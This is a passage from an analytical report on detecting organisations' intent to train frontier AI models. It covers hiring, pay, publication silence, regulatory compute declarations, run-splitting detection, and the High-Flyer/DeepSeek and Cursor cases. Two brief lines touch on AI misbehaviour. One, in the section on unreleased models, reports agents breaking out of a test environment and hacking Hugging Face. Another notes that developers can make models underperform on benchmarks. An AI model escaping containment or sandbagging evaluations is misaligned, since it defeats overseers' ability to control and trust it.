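A lack of research advertisements is also weak evidence. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* counts only seven research openings across ten named research teams at OpenAI, and suggests that the company was concentrating on turning existing research into products. But OpenAI can approach researchers directly, and many others will apply without seeing an advertisement. As Epoch AI points out, one listing for a research engineer may lead to ten hires or none. An unknown start-up has to advertise more, so advertisements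 are probably most useful for judging little-known developers.

### What pay and seniority add

Pay can be better evidence than the job advertisement, because an employer can't resell a salary as it can resell chips. Pay is also a clue to how much compute the employer plans to use. Making training 5% more efficient is worth $250 million to a developer planning to spend $5 billion on training compute, but only $2.5 million to one planning to spend $50 million. A $20 million offer to a researcher who could do this would make sense for the first developer but not the second.

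By this reasoning, Meta's very large pay offers to top researchers in 2025 were informative, because they suggested that the company expected to give the recruits a great deal of compute. They were still ambiguous, since a rich company may also overpay to weaken a competitor or reassure its shareholders. Outsiders mostly learn of such offers from leaks, and the leakers may want to drive up their own pay. California requires most employers to include a salary range in job advertisements, but the range leaves out shares, which can be worth far more than the salary.

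Seniority is a less clear signal. In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues found that companies investing in AI ended up with a larger share of junior workers and a smaller share of middle managers and senior staff. A company that starts by recruiting several people who have led large training runs therefore differs from the typical AI adopter. But the study covers whole workforces, and a dozen senior researchers would hardly change the figures for a company of 10,000. The recruits' work in their last job is probably more informative than their rank.

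### Flyorov's letter

A secret project may stop the researchers it hires from publishing. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a Red Army lieutenant, came across some recent foreign scientific journals. Before the war he had helped discover spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei split without anything hitting them. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to urge Stalin to resume Soviet research. In 1943 the army released Flyorov from the front to join the Soviet project.

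Flyorov was right about the project, but the silence began before it. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American history of the bomb, a group of physicists tried to arrange a voluntary halt to publication in the spring of 1939. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused, and papers continued to appear freely for about another year. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed, mainly because of the uranium papers. The United States did not commit to a full-scale bomb effort until the end of 1941. Someone who drew Flyorov's conclusion in the summer of 1940 would have mistaken a precaution for a decision to build.

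The silence had other possible causes too. American scientists had not responded to the Soviet discovery of spontaneous fission, and JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes an account in which this helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. The blog adds that the Soviet Union's August 1939 non-aggression pact with Germany was a good reason for Americans not to reply. Many physicists had also left their normal research for radar and other war work. Flyorov's evidence was stronger than a general drop in physics papers would have been, because papers on a whole topic had disappeared shortly after exciting discoveries.

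Moscow had other warnings besides his letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet intelligence learned of large British and American bomb projects soon after Germany's invasion in June 1941. According to the Wilson Center, an American research institute, Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, after prodding from both his scientists and his spies. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed, but Flyorov reached the right conclusion in a library, without access to any spy's report.

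The editors of *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, published the withheld papers only in 1946, as APS News (2024) recounts.

### Silence in a field that publishes less

Flyorov could learn something from missing papers because physicists normally published quickly, but AI companies no longer do so routinely. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size, design and training compute. Companies also stay quiet because a competitor could copy a useful trick within weeks, and this applies equally to a developer with no interest in building frontier models.

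In the example of 200 organisations, suppose that 9 of the 10 that intend to scale publish nothing about training methods, and that 152 of the other 190 don't either, mostly because they have nothing to publish. Publishing nothing then raises the probability of intent only from 5% to 5.6%. Stopping publication would be more informative. If 3 of the 10 and 6 of the 190 used to publish on training and have stopped, an organisation that stops has a one-in-three chance of intending to scale. That is worth following up, although the cause may be a new legal department, a planned share sale or the departure of the team that wrote the papers.

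Universities and state research institutes still publish routinely, so silence from their researchers is closer to what Flyorov saw. If twenty academics in one country who had all worked on training across large clusters stopped publishing within a few months of each other, a secret project would be a serious possibility. Flyorov had to notice the gap by eye, but software can now search for one across thousands of authors. However, governments also know his story, and they could hold back only the important results while letting the researchers keep publishing minor ones.

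### Saying "AGI"

An organisation can also announce its aims. OpenAI's 2018 charter stated the aim of building AGI, which could easily have been dismissed then as a recruiting slogan. The statement turned out to be an accurate guide, as OpenAI has since spent billions of dollars a year on research compute. But such statements are easy to make, and many companies can make them during a boom.

The definition of AGI is loose even among leading developers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. If OpenAI's president leaves that open, an observer can hardly tell from the statement "we are building AGI" how much compute a start-up plans to use.

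Specific statements are better evidence of intent than vague ones. In April 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, announced that it wanted to push its model training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute", and that it would now use xAI's Colossus data centres. Cursor named both the missing resource and the supplier, so outsiders could check the claim. It later announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much compute. A company without such a plan would have had little to gain from promising a model its customers could soon ask to see.

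### Products built on another developer's model

A company can launch a chatbot without training a model or employing anyone who has trained a large one. It can pay to send users' questions to another developer's model, or it can run an open-weight model on rented chips. Launching a pilot had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in the earlier example, and the ratio for a pilot on someone else's model should probably be closer to 1.

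In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation that examined Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They concluded that companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American systems. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds from the report that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the preceding year, and that the best-placed American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees consulted.

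DoorDash told investigators that it had put 25 Chinese model families to real use, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on computing and serving for each, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). In the earlier option example, a $10 million pilot was worth running if the developer saw more than a 5% chance of success. With the same payoff, a $5,000 trial needs only a 1 in 40,000 chance, so DoorDash could sensibly try a model for almost any purpose. These trials also test whether a particular task can be automated, which has little to do with whether training a model would be profitable.

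Heavy use of a model isn't evidence of intent to train one either. Airbnb's assistant, which runs on a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen, handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, and a fine-tuned model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The committees' April letter to Airbnb, quoted in *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), noted that the company had publicly said it chose Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". Those are also reasons not to train its own model. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so an observer looking for licence payments would have missed this use.

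The chairmen were worried about dependence, which could in principle push a company to train its own models. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But a company can keep using a model it has already downloaded. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, and that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. For a company in that position, switching to another supplier's model is much cheaper than a frontier training run.

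The three companies were case studies, so the report can't show what share of adopters go on to train.

### When the product pays for the model

Anysphere is the exception among the three. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, Cursor's main model, under its own name. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that within hours of the release, a developer known as Fynn inspected the software's internet traffic and found a label identifying the model as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A co-founder acknowledged that the company should have disclosed the use of Kimi K2.5. Anyone who assumed Anysphere had trained Composer 2 from scratch would have overestimated the company's progress.

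Fynn's summary of Composer 2 as "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" (reinforcement learning) understated what Anysphere had done. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued Kimi's pretraining on a large collection of mostly programming data. It had tested this step on a smaller Qwen model at three levels of compute, to see whether more pretraining improved the results of the reinforcement learning that followed. A company that only wanted to put someone else's model in its product would have had no use for this small scaling study.

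Cursor did more of the training itself with each release. Composer 1.5 used over 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the first Composer, and Composer 2 added continued pretraining. After Composer 2.5, which used the same Kimi base, Cursor turned to the model it was training from scratch on Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI, the merged AI business of SpaceX and xAI. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*, that the partners were aiming to compete with the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI. On 14 August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company.

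Cursor's product had supplied the money, data and motive that a developer needs to scale. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) puts Cursor's annualised revenue at nearly $2.6 billion, about 18 times what MiniMax spent on research and development compute in a year. Much of that revenue probably went to the companies whose models Cursor resold, but it also attracted a buyer willing to pay $60 billion in shares. The product also produced data on how programmers use AI. Cursor had a motive to scale because its customers were paying mainly for the quality of the model, and some of its suppliers sold competing coding tools.

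DoorDash and Airbnb also have money and data, but a better model would only make their customer support somewhat cheaper. An observer should therefore ask how much of a product's appeal comes from the model. When the model is most of what customers pay for, rapid growth is a reason to reconsider a company that seemed only to use AI models, not develop them. The launch itself is still weak evidence of intent to scale, and one case can't show how often successful products lead to scaling.

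### Models that stay inside

A developer can finish a frontier model before selling any product based on it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The same day, Reuters reporter Seetharaman wrote that the model was significantly more capable than the best one OpenAI then sold. Astra went on sale two days later. Anyone who judged OpenAI only by its products would have underestimated it for almost four weeks, and could have done so for longer if OpenAI had kept quiet.

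Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, even though it had paid for the training and intended to release the model.

Such gaps may become common. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had models far more powerful than anything they had released. She drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones. The two policies would look the same from outside for months, because releases would stop under either one. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

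If developers do keep their best models to themselves, the absence of a product loses its value as evidence. In the example of 200 organisations, never launching a pilot lowered the probability of intent to scale to 1.3%, because nearly every serious organisation launched one. If only 60% of serious organisations launched one, the same share as among the rest, the absence of a product would not change the probability.

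For now, other clues still reveal some unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a number theory problem open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Both companies wanted people to know about these results. A developer that wanted to hide its model would keep the proofs private, and outsiders might then learn of the model only by accident. The AI platform Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's unreleased agents by accident, when the agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the platform.

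## What developers must declare to regulators

Outsiders wouldn't have to learn of developers' plans by accident if the law required developers to describe them. A few laws go part of the way by imposing duties on developers that know or intend that a training run will exceed a certain amount of compute.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | When it applies to a developer | What the developer must report about a coming run | Status |
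|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | When it passes the threshold or knows that it will | That it will pass, with evidence | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | When it starts a run meant to pass the threshold | Nothing | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | As in California | Nothing | In force from January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | When it planned such a run | The plan | Ended in January 2025 |

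### Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Under *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will, so it may have to report a training run that is still planned. In its guidelines, the Commission justifies this early notice on the ground that large runs need "the upfront allocation of compute resources", so providers can know in advance that they will pass the threshold, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

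The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

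It is less clear whether a developer must report a model that it plans to keep to itself. Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure* explains that the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before that point. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also points towards early notice, since it requires providers to notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk. If the Act covered only models placed on the market, a developer could build a frontier model without having to notify the Commission until it was ready to sell it.

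California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model and has used, or "intends to use", more than 10²⁶ operations on it. A developer that starts a run planned for 2 × 10²⁶ operations is therefore covered from the first day. A developer that has bought the chips and finished its small test runs, but hasn't started training the model, is not covered, however firm its plans. The law doesn't require anyone to file a training plan.

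The main reports under SB 53 come after a developer's early steps. A frontier developer must publish a short report when it deploys a model, and must tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. Those summaries could alert officials to an unreleased model, but only once the model is ready for internal use.

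New York's RAISE Act has the same definition. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered only developers that had already trained a frontier model and had spent over $100 million on compute for such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version applies from the start of training, so it is stricter than the 2025 version in this respect.

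New York also adds a register, which opened for filings in November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer with revenue above $500 million can't develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but need not mention chips or planned training runs. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, most of which will probably be well known already. The law covers only nongovernmental organisations, so a government body with a secret project would not appear on the list. But New York's regulators have the power to add reporting requirements, which they could use to ask for developers' plans.

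In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations while still planning them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress had passed no law setting general rules for private AI systems by 4 November 2026, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026).

### When a developer knows

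How early the EU gets its notice depends on when a developer can be said to know that a run will pass 10²⁵ operations. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, studied this for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, though their views are not the Commission's. They identified six points at which a developer's estimate becomes firmer:

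| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows about compute |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | The most it could use |
| Design of the model | 1–3 months before | A rough figure, from the model's approximate size and the amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A better estimate, based on small runs |
| Commitment of resources | Up to 2 weeks before | A confident estimate, with the chips set aside |
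| Start of training | Day 0 | How fast the run is using compute |
| End of training | 2–6 months after the start | The total |

The study recommends that developers notify regulators at the fourth point, when they are confident of their estimate but haven't yet spent most of the money. Its timings are approximate, because developers keep their processes private, and they are also inconsistent. One passage of the summary puts the moment of sufficient certainty one to three weeks before training, while another puts the final decision on compute three to four weeks before.

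A duty tied to knowledge still requires notice much earlier than one tied to completion. Suppose a developer plans a 120-day run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations and sets aside the chips ten days before it starts. If setting aside the chips starts the two-week notice period, the notice is due on day 4 of training. If the period began only when the run passed 10²⁵ operations, on day 24, the notice would be due on day 38. If it began at the end of the run, the notice would be due on day 134, after the model was finished. And if the Commission decided that developers know as soon as their scaling experiments are done, say six weeks before training, the notice would be due four weeks before training. Erben and colleagues therefore ask for a clear standard of "reasonable certainty".

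Some developers may never have a single moment of commitment, because they keep updating the same model or add months of reinforcement learning to an old one. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring these developers to give notice when they commit to a training programme that they expect to pass the threshold within a set time.

Even a notice six weeks before training comes after most early steps. By then the developer has hired its staff, bought or rented its chips and probably finished its ladder of small runs. If it built its own data centre, it broke ground perhaps two years earlier.

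### Sharing plans before training

In 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training, and to share with governments what they couldn't publish. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) proposed how companies should put this into practice. Before a frontier run, a company could disclose when it expects to start and finish, how much compute it will use, what kind of data it will train on and how capable it expects the model to be. It could also disclose where the cluster is and who owns it, how it will protect the model from theft, how it will monitor training for surprises, and who will test the model and for how long.

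Belfield mainly argues that governments used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's announcement, when it was too late to prepare and easy to overreact. With a few months' notice, official testers could set aside staff, and security agencies could help protect the computing cluster. Disclosure would also make it easier to hold companies to their word, because anyone could compare the testing they promised with the testing they did.

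Regulators can also check the details against each other. Scaling laws relate compute, data and expected results, so figures that don't fit together would prompt questions. This would also help separate serious plans from boasts, since a start-up with only a press release would find it hard to produce a training schedule, a cluster and a dataset that were consistent with one another.

Belfield argues that declarations would not burden companies much, because they already have the information and writing it down costs little compared with the training run. He takes commercial secrecy more seriously, since start dates and compute reveal release plans and costs to competitors. He proposes publishing some details and giving others only to governments. He is less convincing when he suggests that a cluster's purpose will be obvious anyway, because one gigawatt is too big to serve users economically.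 DeepSeek, for example, plans to install at least 160,000 chips to serve users.

The larger weakness is that the Seoul promises are voluntary, and most of the companies that made them already had clear ambitions. The 2023 executive order was still in force when Belfield listed it among the existing legal requirements, but Trump revoked it that same month.

### What a declaration is worth

A developer with no plan to train a large model has little reason to notify the Commission of one, because notifying brings duties to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. In the example of 200 organisations, of which 10 intend to scale, suppose 6 of the 10 file a notice within a year, and 1 of the other 190 does so because its lawyers are cautious. An organisation that files then has an 86% chance of intending to scale, higher than for any early step so far. One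 that doesn't file still has a 2.1% chance.

The notice loses much of this value as 10²⁵ operations becomes a common amount of training compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a run of that size costs about $7 million, and it uses only 2% of the compute that xAI probably used for Grok 4. They also mention aggressive projections in which hundreds of models could pass the threshold by 2026, though these are very uncertain. If 20 of the 190 other organisations file, the chance that a filer intends to scale falls to 23%.

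Developers are more likely to understate their compute than to exaggerate it, so the penalties for false statements matter. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover, which is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. California's ban on false statements is also narrower than the EU's. It covers statements about catastrophic risk and developers' own safety frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but not statements about how much compute they plan to use. New York fines companies $1,000 a day for false information in its register until they correct it, but the register doesn't include their plans.

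An honest declaration can also turn out to be wrong. OpenAI planned to replace the run it halted in September 2026, so any figure it had declared for that run would have gone out of date. A developer may add reinforcement learning after a promising result and pass a threshold it had meant to stay below. A notice is still good evidence of what the developer intended when it filed. By comparing notices with finished models over several years, a regulator could also learn which developers usually follow their plans.

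A declared compute figure covers only part of a developer's effort. Erben and colleagues would count all the compute that directly adjusts the released model's parameters, including reinforcement learning. Their count would leave out experiments and abandoned models, which used most of the research and development compute at the three developers with published figures.

Small developers mostly fall outside the American laws, which therefore reveal least about the developers whose intentions are hardest to judge. The start-up with 4,000 H100s could pass the EU's threshold in about seven weeks and would have to notify the Commission if it meant to sell the model in Europe. It would need 16 months to pass California's threshold. If it tried, it would count as a frontier developer from the first day, but California's penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The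 legislature wrote into SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that such companies might need further legislation later.

### Checking what developers declare

A regulator can check a declared figure by having the developer calculate it in two ways. One starts from the chips, as in the estimate of the largest run that a data centre allows. The other uses the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, with about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues say the chip-based and model-based methods usually agree to within a factor of two, and they would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. But the developer supplies both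 sets of numbers, so they could agree even if its account were false.

Cloud companies' usage records could supply an independent figure, but Erben and colleagues see mainly legal obstacles. It is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand this information, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. When a cloud company belongs to the same group as the developer, as Google's does, its records are also not very independent.

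Finding runs that nobody declared is harder. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could:

- require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must
- keep a map of large clusters and their owners, partly from satellite images
- look for models that perform too well for the compute their developers report
- protect employees who report violations.

Executive Order 14110 included a version of the second, requiring companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s. The third would also catch honest developers with unusually good algorithms, so it can only show where to ask questions. If the Commission learns of an unreported model with systemic risk, it can classify the model as such on its own initiative under *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* (ai-act-law.eu).

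A developer might also divide one large run among several cloud accounts so that no single part looks large. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting rule. It argues that regulators could usually detect the practice if cloud companies kept records of each large job, verified their customers' identities and pooled the results. Software would flag the jobs that could be training, add up those that seemed to belong together, and refer the customer for inspection if the total was large enough.

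Their method can justify an inspection, but it can't prove that a customer is hiding a run. They set it to err toward false alarms because they consider a missed run worse than a needless inspection. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 large cloud customers are hiding a run, and the method flags all 5 along with 5% of the rest. Only about 9% of the flagged customers would be hiding anything. Many companies use several cloud providers for ordinary reasons, such as price or a shortage of chips.

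Seferis and Fist reached their conclusion by reasoning through possible cases and haven't tested the method on real workloads. The method depends on cloud companies sharing records across borders, which they do only in part today. It wouldn't cover developers that own their data centres. Seferis and Fist expect to have to revise it as training methods change.

If an inspection confirmed that a developer had split a training run to avoid a reporting rule, that would be strong evidence of intent to scale, because an organisation with modest plans would have no reason to do so. A reporting rule therefore makes concealment more suspicious, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for enrichment plants, though to a lesser degree.

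### Capable models below the threshold

Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do, since small models often outperform larger ones, and that fixed thresholds soon go out of date. She also pointed out that neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ has a clear scientific justification. Later models such as Reflection AI's Beam give her argument some support. Beam's training compute probably stayed just below the EU's threshold, even counting reinforcement learning, but the company calls its reasoning frontier-level.

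Erben and colleagues concede that better algorithms will let smaller models catch up. But they argue that the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models at any given time, perhaps the top 10 to 20, and that these still tend to be the ones trained with the most compute. The Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, and it can revise the threshold.

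That defence of the threshold is fair for regulating finished models, but it doesn't help much with early warning, because the Commission can't judge the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. The alternatives are no better. Benchmark scores are available only after training, and a developer can make a model underperform on them. A threshold in money would measure much the same thing as compute, and regulators would have to keep adjusting it as chips became cheaper. Compute is still the most useful number to ask for when trying to learn a developer's plans in advance, though it will miss some capable models.

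Erben and colleagues would raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ operations so that regulators could concentrate on fewer models. Each notice would then be better evidence of an intent to reach the frontier. But the start-up with 4,000 chips, which now has to notify the Commission of a seven-week run, could train for more than a year without having to report anything.

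## How developers that took early steps turned out

Regulators have received too few declarations so far for anyone to compare plans with results, but several developers bought chips or raised money long enough ago for outsiders to see what followed. Studying only today's leaders would make every early step look like a reliable sign that a developer will reach the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all hired well, trained small models and secured a great deal of money before they got there, but Inflection, an American start-up, took the same steps and gave up frontier training in 2024.

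### Choosing cases by the step

A fairer test selects organisations by an early step before looking at what became of them. It could include any organisation that, between 2021 and 2025, first acquired or contracted for about 10,000 advanced chips, or first raised a total of about $1 billion, to build general-purpose models. Both thresholds are approximate. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Yu (2023) reported a common belief that training a large model from scratch takes at least 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. A billion dollars is far more than a company needs to build a product on someone else's model.

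Four of twelve well-known candidates fall short. Adept, which wanted to build AI that could operate software, had raised about $415 million by 2023. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, had raised less than $200 million. Stability AI raised about $100 million in 2022, rented several thousand chips and worked mainly on images. The German company Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million in late 2023, but that total included research grants and future orders as well as investment.

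None of the four became a frontier developer. In the summer of 2024, Amazon hired Adept's leaders and Google hired Character.AI's, while Aleph Alpha turned towards helping governments and companies use AI. The billion-dollar threshold therefore looks like a good dividing line, but it would have been hard to apply early. By June 2023, Adept had raised more than three times as much as Mistral, a four-week-old French developer that later passed the threshold.

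The other eight are High-Flyer (the hedge fund behind DeepSeek), xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI.

### A hedge fund with 10,000 chips

Liang Wenfeng and several friends from university set up High-Flyer in 2015 to trade shares with computer models. By 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan ($14 billion). Its interest in AI left a public trail for four years before DeepSeek existed:

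| When | What outsiders could see | How a trading fund could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A new company for AI research | Better trading models |
| 2020 | A cluster of 1,100 A100s, for 200 million yuan | Better trading models |
| 2021 | A cluster of about 10,000 A100s, for 1 billion yuan | More data and more models to test |
| April 2022 | An invitation to outsiders to train models on the cluster | Spare capacity |
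| 2022 | A talk at an Nvidia conference on using the cluster efficiently | Recruitment |
| April 2023 | A plan to "explore the essence of AGI" | Publicity for a struggling fund |

Most of these details were on High-Flyer's websites and in its social media posts, which Baptista reviewed for *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China’s DeepSeek* after DeepSeek became famous. The invitation is in High-Flyer's *开始使用 hfai* (2022), a short guide for outside users. Applicants the company approved got an account and a share of the cluster's chips. The guide also described the software High-Flyer had written to train one model across many machines.

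The trading business made all of this look ordinary. In January 2022, *China's quant funds become victims of their own success* (Shen and Li, 2022) described High-Flyer as a top hedge fund that used powerful computers and AI to exploit market opportunities. The description was accurate and seemed to explain the chips. Later that month, the fund publicly denied that its trading had caused a plunge in Chinese shares, as Jiang, Cao and colleagues recount. In February 2023, two months before the AGI statement, *幻方杀入赛道投资陷泥沼 量化巨头押注赛道引争议* (Wang, 2023) covered four new High-Flyer funds that tracked particular industries. Two had lost money since the previous July, one of them more than 17%. A reader who knew High-Flyer from such stories could easily have taken its announcement about AGI as a distraction.

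The trading explanation was weaker than it looked, though, mainly because the second cluster was so large. At a hypothetical fee of 1% a year, it would have cost High-Flyer a full year's client fees. According to Yu, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 such chips in 2023, and the others were large technology companies. No other trading fund seems to have needed so many. Liang told Yu that for trading alone "just a few cards would be enough". He said this after announcing his plans, when he had reason to present the cluster as part of a longer quest, but the rarity of the purchase supports his claim.

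The cluster was also very large for 2021. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's speed at 16-bit precision, so 10,000 of them matched about 3,200 H100s, slightly fewer than the retailer and the start-up each ordered. At 30% of top speed, the cluster could have performed about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, more than 20 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Anyone who did this calculation in 2021 would have known that a hedge fund could, in theory, train a larger model than any yet described in public.

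### Whether High-Flyer already had a plan

High-Flyer's ability to train a large language model doesn't show that it planned to in 2021, and the design of its cluster suggests that it hadn't decided. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi et al., 2024), the company's own account, explains that most popular models then had fewer than a billion parameters and needed little memory. High-Flyer therefore bought a cheaper version of the A100 and gave each group of eight chips one network card, where Nvidia's standard server had nine. The cluster cost about half as much as one built to Nvidia's design. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so a company set on copying it would probably have paid for faster connections.

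But High-Flyer's engineers left room for direct links between pairs of chips, and installed them once large language models took off. Leaving room was a cheap hedge. The account dates from 2024, when the engineers had an interest in seeming far-sighted, but the physical design is consistent with it.

Two events then made the option much more valuable. In September 2022 the United States banned exports of the A100 to China, so High-Flyer's competitors could no longer easily buy the chips it already had. In November OpenAI released ChatGPT. Liang told Yu that his company began hiring for its language model team at the end of that year, and DeepSeek got its name the following May. High-Flyer therefore probably decided to build large language models in the winter of 2022–23, more than a year after it bought the chips. By then, owning a cluster that nobody in China could easily replace had become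 a reason to scale.

Liang had also told people what he wanted. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) repeats a business partner's account to the *Financial Times* of a nerdy man who wanted a cluster of 10,000 chips so that he could develop AI himself. "We didn't take him seriously," the partner said, because it seemed possible only for giants like ByteDance and Alibaba, although Liang was on his way to having the means. The story may have improved with hindsight, but it is a reason to take a plain statement of intent seriously even when the person making it seems too small to act on it.

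Some clues came from hiring. Longport's *That quantitative big shot who hoarded tens of thousands of chips* reports that the company advertised for humanities graduates to help build a store of knowledge about history, culture and science, and that this attracted attention among Chinese fund managers. A trading model has little use for such knowledge. For anyone who considered why the company wanted it, the advertisement was better evidence of the company's intent than the chips, although it cost much less.

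Today, the same clues would be weaker evidence of intent to scale, because a large chip order from a fund in 2026 could well be for trading. Caixin Global (2025) reports that other Chinese trading funds are investing heavily in AI and language models, and Shen and Ranganathan's *After DeepSeek, Chinese fund managers beat High-Flyer's path to AI* describes an AI arms race among the country's asset managers.

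### DeepSeek from 2023 to 2026

DeepSeek lacked several things that observers expect of a serious developer. Liang told Yu in 2023 that venture capital firms were reluctant to invest because they wanted products and a way to sell their shares. He hired mostly recent graduates and, in July 2024, said nobody on the team behind the V2 model had returned from abroad. DeepSeek still had no consumer product then. An analyst who counted investors, famous recruits and products would have ranked it well below Inflection.

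DeepSeek had a patient owner instead. In the same 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* also translates, Liang said that he had no plans to raise money and that his problem was the ban on advanced chips. But High-Flyer's funds shrank from over 100 billion yuan in 2021 to just over 20 billion by February 2025, according to Yicai Global (2025). High-Flyer kept paying for DeepSeek while its own business contracted, which is strong evidence of commitment.

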